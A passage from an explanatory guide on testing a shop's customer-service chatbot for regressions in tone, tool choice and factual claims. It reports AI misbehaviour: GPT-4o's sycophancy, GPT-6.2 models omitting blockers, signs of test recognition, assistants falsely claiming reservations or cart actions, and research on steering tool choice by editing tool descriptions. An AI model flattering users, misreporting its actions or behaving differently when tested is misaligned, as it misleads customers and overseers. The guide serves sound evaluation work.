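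Yang and colleagues tested models on wrong results, so the rates they found do not apply to blank ones. A shop's assistant may handle wrong stock figures worse than the models in the experiment did. Those models could sometimes answer from their training, but training cannot tell a model how many benches are in a warehouse today. It is safer for the shop's program to return a plain message that the lookup failed and for the prompt to instruct the model to tell the customer, although the shop still relies on the model to do so.

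The other change in this group is an edit to a tool's description. A model cannot inspect the software behind a tool, so it chooses based on the tool's name, a short description and a list of the inputs it accepts. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, measured how much the description affects the choice. They took 258 requests that each needed one tool, added a second tool that did exactly the same thing, and presented the pair in both orders. They then added a sentence to one of the descriptions, saying that the tool was the most effective and should be used whenever possible. GPT-4.1 used the praised tool correctly in 78.3 percent of cases and the original in 10.5 percent, a ratio of more than seven to one. Combining several edits raised the ratio above eleven to one.

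GPT-4.1 handled 78.9 percent of requests correctly with the added sentence and 81 percent when the descriptions were identical, so a score for final answers would have barely shown that the model had switched tools. The order of the tools in the list also had a large effect. Given two identical tools with identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 used the first correctly in 80.2 percent of cases and the second in 13.6 percent. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, never used the second correctly.

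In that experiment the choice of tool made no difference to the result, so the models had no good reason to prefer either. The shop's assistant would have a reason, so editing a description probably has less effect there, but it could still matter. For example, the assistant might have a stock lookup, which is current, and a search of the product pages, which the vendor copies once a week. If somebody adds to the search tool's description that it provides "the latest product information", more questions about stock may go to last week's pages, even though the stock lookup is unchanged and still works.

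### An old prompt under a new model

Operators write a system prompt by trial and error against one model, so it comes to contain corrections for that model's habits. Suppose the shop's first model tended to reply "out of stock" without suggesting anything else, so the staff added the line "Never turn a customer away without offering an alternative." The model then began to suggest the acacia bench. A newer model with the same prompt may apply that line more literally and also offer an alternative to the assembly service, making an out-of-scope referral to a firm the shop has never heard of.

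Before each release, Anthropic adjusts Claude Code to the new model, because each model behaves slightly differently. Since the events of April, it has also run a broad set of tests on each model whenever the prompt changes, and it has told its developers to apply instructions meant for one model only to that model.

Changing the model can also change which tools a chatbot chooses. When Faghih and colleagues added to a tool's description that it was "maintained", GPT-4.1 used it almost five times as often as an identical tool without the addition, while Qwen2.5-7B used the two about equally often. Model updates can change a chatbot's tone too. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering.

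In a small study, *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) compared seven Claude models on identical prompts. They wrote 25 programming prompts about authentication, data checking and structured output, and entered each one by hand three to five times in Anthropic's web interface. Code for authentication and databases stayed fairly stable across models, but structured output, which is text in a strict format for other software to read, varied more. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an unrequested extra layer of data, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of the requested Python. If a shop's chatbot added such a layer around an order number, the refund program could fail to find the number, and staff might well look for the fault in that program rather than in the chatbot.

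Ordinary sampling could explain one result in that study that Chishti and colleagues take to suggest a silent change on Anthropic's servers. A database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. If an unchanged model writes safe code 80 percent of the time and somebody runs the prompt three times a day, there is about a one-in-four chance that every run passes on the first day and at least one fails on the second. Chishti and colleagues saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, and they list normal randomness among the possible causes. The web interface also gave them no fixed version number to record. Their study is best taken as showing that format can change between models, with too few runs to estimate how often.

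### Faults on the provider's servers

Silent changes on servers do happen. The best evidence is a provider's own report, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025. It covers three faults that overlapped in August and early September of that year, none of which involved a new model or prompt.

From August 5, the company's software sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. At first this affected 0.8 percent of requests to that model. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread its traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16 percent. Once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too, so one customer at a shop could have had a poor conversation from beginning to end while the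 next had a normal one.

The second fault began on August 25. A configuration error on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so a few people who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. An operator can catch this with a simple check for characters from the wrong script, and Anthropic has since added such a check before it deploys changes.

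The third fault was far harder to see. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and it sometimes dropped the most probable one. If "No" is the right answer and has a 97 percent chance of coming next, while "Yes" has 3 percent, dropping "No" makes the reply wrong. The fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it could come and go depending on which operations had run just before or whether debugging tools were on. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the fault, but Anthropic removed it in August, believing it had fixed the underlying cause.

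Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly, the company says, because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. It also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. The company has since committed to running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve real users.

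A shop with 500 tests would have done no better in the first weeks. With 0.8 percent of requests misrouted, about four of its tests would have gone to the wrong servers, and some of those would have passed anyway. Two shops with the same model and prompt could also have had quite different failure rates in August, depending on the platform they used to reach the model. The misrouted share peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's, and the other two faults did not affect outside platforms.

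Operators also had to wait for an explanation. On September 12, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in its public notice of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes. It published the full technical report by September 17. In the meantime, an operator with a dated list of its own changes could at least have ruled those out as the cause.

### Regressions behind a steady average

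Most teams summarise a test run as one number, the share of tests that passed. The change in that number after an edit is

(repairs − regressions) / number of tests

where a repair is a test that used to fail and now passes. The formula gives zero when nothing has changed. It also gives zero when 20 tests have improved and 20 have got worse.

Suppose the shop passes 460 of its 500 tests, or 92 percent, and then edits the prompt to make the assistant friendlier. Twenty tone tests that used to fail now pass, but 20 referral tests that used to pass now fail because the friendlier assistant tends to recommend somebody who can help, so the score is still 92 percent. If the suite contains 40 referral tests and all of them passed before the edit, the pass rate on referrals has fallen from 100 percent to 50 percent. If 2 percent of the shop's 40,000 monthly conversations raise a request like the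 ones in those tests, then at that failure rate about 400 customers a month will get a referral that the shop never approved.

Badagi and colleagues give a similar example of a prompt change that helps 90 percent of cases and harms the other 10. In research on new model versions, the harmed cases are called "negative flips", a term Chishti and colleagues take from earlier work by Echterhoff and others. They propose grouping tests by the kind of harm a failure would do and giving each group its own threshold, so that a gain in one cannot offset a loss in another. In their example of a programming assistant, one group needs a pass rate above 95 percent and another allows no failures. The furniture shop might tolerate an occasional missing greeting but no invented firms. Chishti and colleagues admit that they set their own thresholds by intuition, and how to set them well is still an open problem.

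OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem in a separate section, "Blocker Deception".

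These tests did not involve customer service, but the same thing could happen in a shop. If the stock lookup timed out and the program correctly reported the failure, the assistant might still answer the question about the bench without mentioning that it could not check. An operator that moved to GPT-6.2 because of its overall results might have weakened the safeguard it had built against failed lookups. OpenAI found that added instructions substantially reduce the omissions in Codex, its programming assistant. A business that builds its own assistant on the model would have to write and test its own instructions.

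The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the steady scores are reassuring. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, he points out that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. He expects such tests to become more misleading over time and thinks that equal scores therefore indicate a decline. This is his interpretation, and a question about a garden bench gives a model far fewer clues that it is being tested than an elaborate safety test does. Still, a score only reflects behaviour with customers if the model responds to the test as it would to a customer.

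When staff count individual regressions instead of watching the average, many of the regressions they find will be false. Suppose each of the shop's 500 tests has a 90 percent chance of passing, both before and after an edit that has no effect. If each test runs once before the edit and once after, the chance that it passes and then fails is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percent. The staff would see about 45 regressions and about 45 repairs, all due to chance.

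The staff can separate real regressions from false alarms by running each of the 45 questions ten more times on the new version. If the chatbot still answers a question correctly 90 percent of the time, the probability that it gets five or fewer right out of ten is about 0.2 percent. If it gets only three right, the regression is very likely real. This check misses any regression that happened to pass the single run, and a question the chatbot now gets wrong half the time has an even chance of passing. To catch those, the staff need to run each question several times on the new version from the start and compare the results with the baseline.

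## Detecting changes in tone

To tell whether an edit has made its assistant curt, the furniture shop needs a definition of "curt" that two employees would apply in the same way. "Tone" is too broad, because an edit can change a reply's warmth, formality or length without affecting the other two.

### Six qualities to score

A program can count words and find most apologies with a word search. A person or a *model judge*, a language model that scores another model's answers against written criteria, has to assess the other qualities.

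| Quality | What the shop records | Scored by |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | A number from 1 (curt) to 5 (friendly and considerate) | People or a model judge |
| Formality | A number from 1 (slang) to 5 (stiff business prose) | People or a model judge |
| Length | Number of words | A program |
| Apology | Whether the reply apologises when the shop's prompt requires it | A word search, with a person for doubtful cases |
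| Flattery | Praise for the customer, or agreement with a claim that is wrong | People or a model judge |
| Claims to be human | Any mention of a family, a body or a personal past | A word search and a model judge |

Each number on a scale needs a description. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026), which compares emails written by people and by models, uses a seven-point empathy scale that runs from cold, with no compromise or concern, to warm and accommodating. The shop should not copy this scale unchanged, because "accommodating" describes what the assistant agrees to as well as its tone, so an assistant that kindly refuses a refund would lose points for the refusal.

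Examples make the numbers clearer still. For the bench question, "Out of stock. Due in three weeks. No assembly." could be a 1. The same facts in full sentences, without a greeting or apology, could be a 3, and the reply that thanks the customer and apologises could be a 5. *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026) puts examples for each score band in the judge's prompt, so anyone can check the criteria the judge was given. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) gives its judge three examples rated by people, with the raters' written reasons. That judge's ratings matched people's more closely on emotional tone than on how humanlike a reply seemed, so a yes-or-no question about specific statements is probably safer than a scale for detecting claims to be human.

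The instructions should also separate describing a reply from judging whether it was appropriate. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) tells its judges to describe the reply and not to adjust a score for how well it suits the situation. If a customer writes "Yes or no, is it in stock?", the answer "No" gets a 1 for warmth even though the customer may be happy with it.

Some qualities appear only in longer conversations, so a set of single questions would miss them. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) tracked 14 humanlike behaviours and found that most first occurred after several turns.

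### Comparing two versions

Suppose the shop wants to compare its assistant before and after a prompt edit. It takes 40 questions from real conversations, some with their earlier turns included, and has each version answer every question ten times using the same frozen stock record. It then removes the version labels and shuffles the replies, because an employee who dislikes the edit might otherwise score the new replies more harshly without meaning to.

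Scorers can rate each reply alone or see two replies to the same question and choose the warmer one. Small differences are easier to notice side by side, but choosing the warmer reply doesn't show how warm it is, since both could be curt.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares successive models from the same company on 40 personality traits, including friendliness and enthusiasm. The largest difference between versions, averaged over the traits, was 0.26 for ChatGPT models and 0.13 for both Google's Gemini models and Anthropic's. These models are now old, so the ranking of the companies may no longer hold. The result still gives operators a reason to rerun their tone tests whenever they change models.

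### A steady average with more curt replies

Suppose that after the edit, the average warmth score falls from 4.1 to 4.0, while the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around their average, rises from 0.4 to 0.9. A manager who looked only at the average would probably ignore the change.

Under a normal approximation, which assumes a bell-shaped spread, the share of replies below 3 depends on how many standard deviations 3 lies below the average:

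before: (3 − 4.1) / 0.4 = −2.75, or about 0.3 percent of replies

after: (3 − 4.0) / 0.9 = −1.11, or about 13 percent of replies

If the scored replies are typical of the shop's 40,000 monthly conversations, the number of customers who get a reply below 3 rises from about 120 to about 5,300 a month. The average hardly moves because many others now get warmer replies.

Comparing pairs of replies would not reveal the problem either. If the shop draws one reply at random from each version, the new version's reply is warmer about 46 percent of the time, which looks like a near tie.

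The bell curve is only a rough guide here, because with an average of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.9 it also puts 13 percent of replies above 5, the top of the scale. The shop should therefore count the low scores directly. In a sample of 100 replies from each version, it might find none below 3 before the edit and 13 after. If the edit had made no difference, the chance of all 13 coming from the new version would be less than one in 10,000. In the same sample, the drop of 0.1 in the average is about the size of its standard error, so chance could easily explain it.

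This calculation treats the replies as independent, but answers to the same question tend to resemble one another. The shop should check how many different questions produced the low scores. Thirteen curt replies to 13 different questions suggest a general change in tone, but if they all answer the same two questions, the cause may be local, such as an old script.

### How model judges err

A judge that compares two replies may favour the first or the second because of its position. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured this position bias in 21 judges as the distance between 50 percent and the share of verdicts that went to the first reply, with every pair shown in both orders. It ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Rerunning the test does not expose the bias, because the judge repeats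 it. Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 out of 1 when it judged the same pairs again.

Strong judges are less affected by the order of the answers, but it can still change their verdicts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when the two answers were swapped. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running each comparison in both orders. If the preference flips, the operator records a tie or asks a person to decide.

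Taking several votes from one judge helps the shop little, because the votes tend to be wrong in the same cases. Yang, Hou and Yang estimated the correlation between the errors of repeated votes at 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen 3 judges, where a correlation of 1 would mean that extra votes add no information.

The evidence is mixed on whether length affects a judge's verdict. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between the difference in length and the verdict in any of their 21 judges, but they caution that they used only one set of instructions. Yang, Hou and Yang padded answers with harmless filler and measured a bias of roughly 0.13 in the MiniMax judges and 0.55 in the smallest Qwen 3 judge. The two studies used different tests and mostly different judges, so both results can be right. The shop can test its own judge by adding a neutral sentence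 to some replies and checking whether their warmth scores rise.

Length causes more trouble when the operator asks a judge to rate it. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had people and three model judges rate how wordy various models were. The judges' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the people's. People were evidently responding to something besides length, perhaps needless disclaimers and preambles. The shop should count words with a program and ask people whether a reply contains too much that the customer did not need.

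*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* also suggests cutting the longer answer to 120 percent of the shorter one's length before judging. This would be a mistake when scoring tone, since the cut could remove a closing apology or offer of help.

Model judges also use scales differently from people. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which model judges avoided extreme scores and mostly gave scores near the middle. At the shop, a judge that rarely gave a 1 or a 2 would score many curt replies as 3, and the rise from 0.3 to 13 percent might not show up in the results.

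### Checking a judge against people

Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026), two model judges ranked a set of models almost identically, with a concordance of 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, while four people reached only 0.58. Concordance depends on the number of raters, so a fairer comparison is the average correlation between pairs of raters, which is about 0.94 for the judges and 0.44 for the people. The judges also often gave higher scores than the people did, so a limit such as "below 3" may not mean the same thing when a model scores as when employees do.

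The shop should therefore have at least three employees independently score a sample of perhaps 100 replies, deliberately including extra replies that look curt. It should first check how well the employees agree. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) calls this level of agreement the practical ceiling for a judge on subjective criteria. If the employees disagree widely, the shop should improve the criteria before testing a judge on them.

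*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) compared GPT-4o's ratings of dialogues with the average ratings three people gave the same dialogues. The correlation was 0.54 for respectful tone and 0.65 for empathy. The human averages were also noisy, with reliabilities of 0.68 and 0.72, so even an ideal judge could only reach a correlation of about the square root of the reliability, here 0.82 and 0.85. GPT-4o therefore reached roughly 65 percent of the possible maximum for tone and 77 percent for empathy.

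Contreras found similar agreement between people and newer judges, with an average correlation of 0.51 across five qualities. That figure comes from comparing whole models, each rated many times. People agreed only modestly about individual replies, so a judge's scores are better evidence for comparing the coldness of two versions than for deciding whether a particular reply was cold. Contreras also found that models' descriptions of their own behaviour had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings, so asking the assistant how friendly it is would tell the shop very little.

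If the judge gives a simple pass or fail, the percentage of agreement can mislead. Suppose employees find 90 of 100 replies warm enough, and a judge passes all 100. It agrees with them 90 percent of the time and has detected nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side passes a reply. Both are 0.9 in this example, so kappa is zero. On one widely used test of judges, Norman and colleagues found that 85 percent agreement corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48.

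### When the judge itself changes

A judge usually runs on a provider's model too, so an update can change the scores while the assistant stays the same. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of several judges score the same research proposals. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on a set of 48 texts and by 0.73 on a larger set. The shop's warmth scores had a standard deviation of 0.4, so a shift of 0.45 standard deviations would lower their average by 0.18 points, almost twice the drop in the worked example.

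Newer judges are not always stricter. For example, Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score but wrote specific comments on each, so an employee who read only the comments would have thought the judge was working. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores. The same model did not have this problem when it reviewed code, so a judge that works well on one kind of text may not work well on another.

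The simplest precaution is to keep the old replies and have the current judge score them together with the new ones. For monitoring over months, the shop also needs a fixed set of replies that people have scored. As Li (2026) explains in *Who Drifted*, the assistant can't alter these stored replies, so if the judge's scores for them change, the judge has changed. Li's method correctly attributed a real change of Gemini judge to the judge in all 60 runs. A more common approach, repeating an ordinary significance test after each new score, raised false alarms in 75 percent of the runs in which nothing had changed.

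Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls to the new judge are enough to check it before the switch. If the new judge gives nearly every reply the same score, the operator should not use it. If it ranks the replies differently from the old judge, the operator has to rescore the old ones. If it is consistently stricter or more lenient, a correction is enough. Zhang and Yang propose thresholds for each case, but they have tested the check on only a few judge changes and mainly on research proposals.

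### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it started to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

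The update had passed OpenAI's offline tests, which run before release on prepared questions. It had also done well in an A/B test, in which the company compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new model with those of other users. Some expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Several were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good results from the offline and A/B tests. It released the update because of those results and later called this the wrong decision.

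OpenAI attributes the problem to training, in which reward signals rate the model's answers and make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes, including ones to memory and fresher data, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI offered the detailed account as an early assessment, and outsiders cannot check it without the training records.

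The company promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases offer volunteers an early trial. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to communicate even subtle changes in future and to list the known limitations of its updates.

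The furniture shop could make the same mistake if it judged its assistant by customer ratings. A customer who has just read that the bench will arrive by Friday is likely to give a thumbs-up. The GPT-4o testers had noticed a change that no existing test measured, so if two employees say that a new version feels wrong, the shop should ask them to mark the replies that bother them, then write a criterion for what those replies have in common.

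### Olive, February 2026

An early report about Olive, the Woolworths assistant that talked about its mother, came from a customer who had phoned to reschedule a delivery, and appeared on Reddit on February 12, 2026. CX Today's *Woolworths “Angry Mother” AI Chatbot Sparks Concerns Over Misleading Responses* (2026) connected such reports with an upgrade to Google's Gemini in January. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1393* (2026), cites only that article and has "After Gemini Upgrade" in its title. Woolworths instead blamed its old scripted replies about birthdays.

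The dates are evidence against the upgrade as the cause. In January, iTnews' *Woolworths to incorporate agentic AI into its Olive chatbot* described the upgrade as a plan, and CX Today's own article put the customer rollout later in the year. Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats* (2026) reported in February that the new version had not yet arrived. Staff received it first, shortly before Woolworths demonstrated it at a Google conference, according to iTnews' *Woolworths gives agentic-powered Olive chatbot to its 200,000 staff* (2026). Woolworths Group's *Woolworths takes the hassle out of the weekly shop* (2026) announced that customers using the app were due to get it in July.

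One of the reported lines also reads like a scripted joke for a robot character, though a language model could have produced it. Olive told a caller that its uncle, born in the caller's birth year, was "one of the 1st ever fuel cells" and might be the source of its energy. A caller who heard only the part about the uncle's birth year could easily take it as a claim to be human.

Woolworths has not explained why lines that were several years old drew a burst of complaints in February. Wilson points out in *Woolworths AI assistant keeps telling people that it has a mother* that Genesys, a supplier of customer-service software, had published a story about Woolworths using Google Cloud AI for Olive's voice. The complaints concerned phone calls, so Google's software may already have played some part in them, even though the Gemini shopping assistant had not been released. But nobody has published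 evidence that a change to the phone system made the old lines play more often. Woolworths' statement covers the birthday replies but does not specifically address one customer's report that Olive kept claiming to be a real person.

Comparing the assistant before and after a change would not reveal a script that was present in both versions. Testing against a fixed rule, such as "the assistant never claims to have relatives", would catch the script, but only if a test caller gives a date of birth. Operators can also search their stored scripts for words like "mother" and "uncle" without running the assistant. For phone assistants, somebody also needs to listen to the calls, because a judge that reads only transcripts would miss problems like the fake typing sounds one customer complained about.

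### Tone that should vary

One objection to measuring changes in tone is that a good shop assistant doesn't speak to everyone in the same way. A customer whose bench collapsed needs an apology and a serious answer, while one who asks about a bench's width may want only a number. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI similarly said that one default personality could not suit all 500 million people using ChatGPT each week.

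The objection is right about the overall spread of scores, which mixes useful adaptation with random variation. The two can be separated:

total variance = average variance within each situation + variance between the situations' averages

Suppose half the shop's conversations are complaints, with an average warmth of 4.6, and half are stock questions, with an average of 3.8. The standard deviation within each group is 0.3. The total variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 0.09 within the groups plus 0.16 between them, or 0.25, so the overall standard deviation is 0.5 and the overall average is 4.2. Suppose an edit then gives both groups an average of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The overall figures are the same, but the assistant no longer responds to complaints with extra warmth and has become less predictable in both groups.

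The shop can test for this with pairs of messages that differ in one detail. The tone should change if one message adds "it arrived with a broken leg", but not if only the customer's name or the day of the week differs. If customers with certain names regularly get colder replies, the chatbot is biased, which is a more serious problem than inconsistency.

Matching the customer's tone would be a poor rule for the assistant, since GPT-4o was responding to its users' moods when it fuelled their anger. More warmth is not always better, either. Uri Gal writes, in an article republished by the University of Sydney, that people tend to trust warm, humanlike chatbots more, but are also more dissatisfied when one fails them than they would be with a plainly mechanical chatbot. The shop could set a range for each situation, say 4 to 5 for complaints and 3 to 5 for stock questions, and count the replies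 that fall outside it.

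## Detecting invented products, prices and stock

One of the furniture shop's replies about the teak bench was warm but false. It promised a sold-out bench by Friday, declined to provide assembly and said the instructions were easy to follow. Checking the stock record reveals the error but not its cause, because at least six different faults can produce the same false sentence.

### Six causes of one false sentence

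Each cause leaves a different trace in the log, as long as the shop stores everything the model received and every tool call with its result.

| Cause | What the log shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No lookup | No stock call before the reply | Require a lookup before any statement about stock |
| Silent failure | A call that returned a blank or an empty list | Return a plain message that the lookup failed |
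| Out-of-date record | A successful call that returned four benches when the warehouse had none | Update the record more often |
| Wrong record | A successful call about the acacia bench | Improve the search, or have the assistant confirm the product and size |
| Description read as a stock list | No stock figure, only a product page that promises delivery in two days | Take availability only from the stock field |
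| Guess against the evidence | A successful call that returned zero teak benches | Change the instructions or the model, or check replies before sending them |

When a record is out of date, the assistant repeats the wrong figure it received. The fault is in the data, so a better model would give the same wrong figure. The wrong prices from Woolworths' assistant Olive would also be a data fault, if Uri Gal's explanation is right.

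A larger case came to light in March 2026, when OpenAI withdrew a feature that let people buy goods inside ChatGPT. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* criticises the way such services got their product data. They either copied it from merchants' websites or received it in a feed. The data usually covered only what was for sale on the site, and did not show which stock a merchant had planned to sell through the services. As a result, they showed items that were out of stock and exclusive products that the merchant had never meant to sell there. The furniture shop would have the second problem if its assistant offered the public a bench reserved for trade customers. The bench exists and the stock figure is right, but the record has no field for who may buy it.

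Wrong records are common because many product searches return something for every query. They rank products by how closely the descriptions match the customer's words, so an acacia bench can rank first when the teak bench the customer wants is missing from the index. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) tested eight shopping assistants that used this kind of search. The search always returned products, but between 29 and 43 percent of the relevant searches, depending on the assistant, found none of the products the customer had asked for and still needed. Some of these failures came from the assistant's choice of search words, so improving the search software alone may not be enough.

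Descriptive text causes a subtler error. The teak bench's page might include the line "pairs well with our teak side table", although the shop stopped selling the table last year. If the assistant suggests the table, it is relying on a real source, but one that doesn't show what is for sale. A rule that the assistant may offer only products with a current catalogue entry prevents this error on every page, whereas deleting the line fixes only one.

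The last cause in the table is the only one where the model was given the right figure and wrote something else. Staff who call every false statement a hallucination and respond by changing the model will leave most of the other faults in place.

### Checking a reply claim by claim

Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde built a checker that a shop could copy. A language model first splits the assistant's reply into claims and labels each as an action, a number or an attribute (a description of a product). The checker then compares action claims with the tool log, and number claims with the catalogue and the customer's cart. Only attribute claims go to a model judge, which compares each with the product's catalogue entry. The judge decides whether the entry supports the claim, whether the assistant has embellished or contradicted the entry, or whether the claim has no basis there. This last verdict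 also covers products that do not exist.

Suppose the customer answers the warm reply with "Great, can you hold one for me?" and the assistant writes "Done, I've reserved one for you." The assistant's two replies contain five claims.

| Claim | Type | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teak bench is in stock | Number | Stock record at the time: 0 | Unsupported |
| It can arrive by Friday | Number | Next delivery in three weeks | Unsupported |
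| The shop doesn't offer assembly | Attribute | The assembly page agrees | Supported |
| The instructions are easy to follow | Attribute | The product page doesn't describe them | Unsupported |
| The assistant has reserved a bench | Action | No reservation call in the log | Unsupported |

The score is the share of checkable claims that pass:

H = 1 − |B| / |V|

Here V is the set of claims that the checker can verify, B is the set of those that fail, and the bars mean "the number of". Three of the four claims in the first reply fail, so H = 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. Including the second reply gives H = 1 − 4/5 = 0.2.

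The score depends on choices the shop has to make in advance. If it treats "easy to follow" as an opinion and leaves it out, the first reply scores 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. Adding true statements can also raise the score without making a reply less misleading. If the assistant had added that the bench seats three and is made of solid teak, both true, the strict score would have doubled to 0.5, but the customer would still have been misled about getting a bench on Friday. The shop should therefore also count the conversations that contain at least one false statement about price, stock or delivery. H also doesn't penalize omissions, so an assistant that answers the stock question with an accurate description of the wood scores 1.

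To verify a price or stock figure, the checker needs the catalogue as it stood when the assistant replied. The simplest way to provide this is to save each lookup result with a timestamp and keep a dated history of stock and price changes.

With both records, the shop can compare the reply with the lookup's result to check whether the assistant reported it correctly, and compare that result with the stock history to check whether the data was accurate. A reply that says "out of stock" without any lookup may happen to be right, but the shop should still count it as unsupported, because the same reply will be wrong when the benches arrive.

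To catch phantom actions, a checker must accept only tool calls that succeeded before the assistant claimed the result. In one of Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde's trials, a simulated customer asked for a cap and a beanie, and the assistant replied that it had added both to the cart, though it had made no call to do so. After the customer pointed out that the cart had not changed, the assistant did make calls to add items. A checker that looked for a matching call anywhere in the log would therefore have passed the original false statement. Promises need a separate rule because they describe actions that haven't happened yet. The checker should flag "I'll email you when the bench is back" if the assistant has no tool that can send or schedule an email.

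Even the checks against records depend on a language model to find the claims. If the model misses "by Friday", the date is never checked. The shop can estimate how often this happens by having an employee list the claims in a sample of replies and comparing that list with the model's.

The judge is the weakest part of the procedure. *PACESHOP*, a benchmark from Amazon (Lyu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), plants known defects in valid shopping replies, including claims that the product evidence does not support. Averaged over seven models, judges scored about 0.73 or 0.74 when they only had to tell good replies from bad. On the tests of whether evidence supported a claim, the average ranged from 0.40 to 0.62, depending on the judge's instructions. The best result came from instructions that required the judge to name the type of defect, its location and the evidence. A shop's judge should have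 to quote the catalogue line that supports or contradicts each claim, which also lets an employee check the verdict quickly.

Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde did not compare their judge's scores with human scores. They had a second model, GPT-5.4, rescore 300 trials from two of the assistants, and its scores for unsupported claims were 0.052 lower on average because it found more faults. Their figures for attributes are therefore less certain than those for numbers.

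Checking claims cost a median of $17.79 per 160 trials, or about 11 cents per conversation. At that price, the furniture shop would pay roughly $4,400 a month to check all 40,000 conversations, or $111 to check a random thousand. The shop's conversations are probably shorter than those in the trials, where customers often filled a whole cart, so its cost should be lower. Once a program has found the claims, checking the log for claimed reservations that were never made costs almost nothing.

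### How small error rates add up

A claim is a small unit, and a customer usually reads several in one conversation. If each claim has an independent probability p of being false, the chance that a conversation with n claims contains at least one false claim is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 2 percent and n = 6, the chance that a conversation contains at least one false claim is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11 percent. If a quarter of the shop's monthly conversations contain six such claims, about 1,140 customers a month will read something false about a product. To reduce that chance to 1 percent, the shop would need an error rate of about 0.17 percent per claim.

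Errors are not always independent. If the whole stock system is down, all six claims may be wrong in the same few conversations. In the extreme case where errors always occur together, only 2 percent of conversations are affected, but all six claims in each are wrong. Scattered and clustered errors need different responses, so the shop should count affected conversations directly instead of relying on the formula.

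### Eight small shopping assistants

The fullest published figures on the three kinds of claim come from the same study by Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde. They ran eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, through 160 trials each in a simulated shop with 10,000 products. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customers. In the ordinary shopping trials, each customer had a hidden list of products to buy and revealed it all at once or gradually, sometimes postponing a decision and returning to it.

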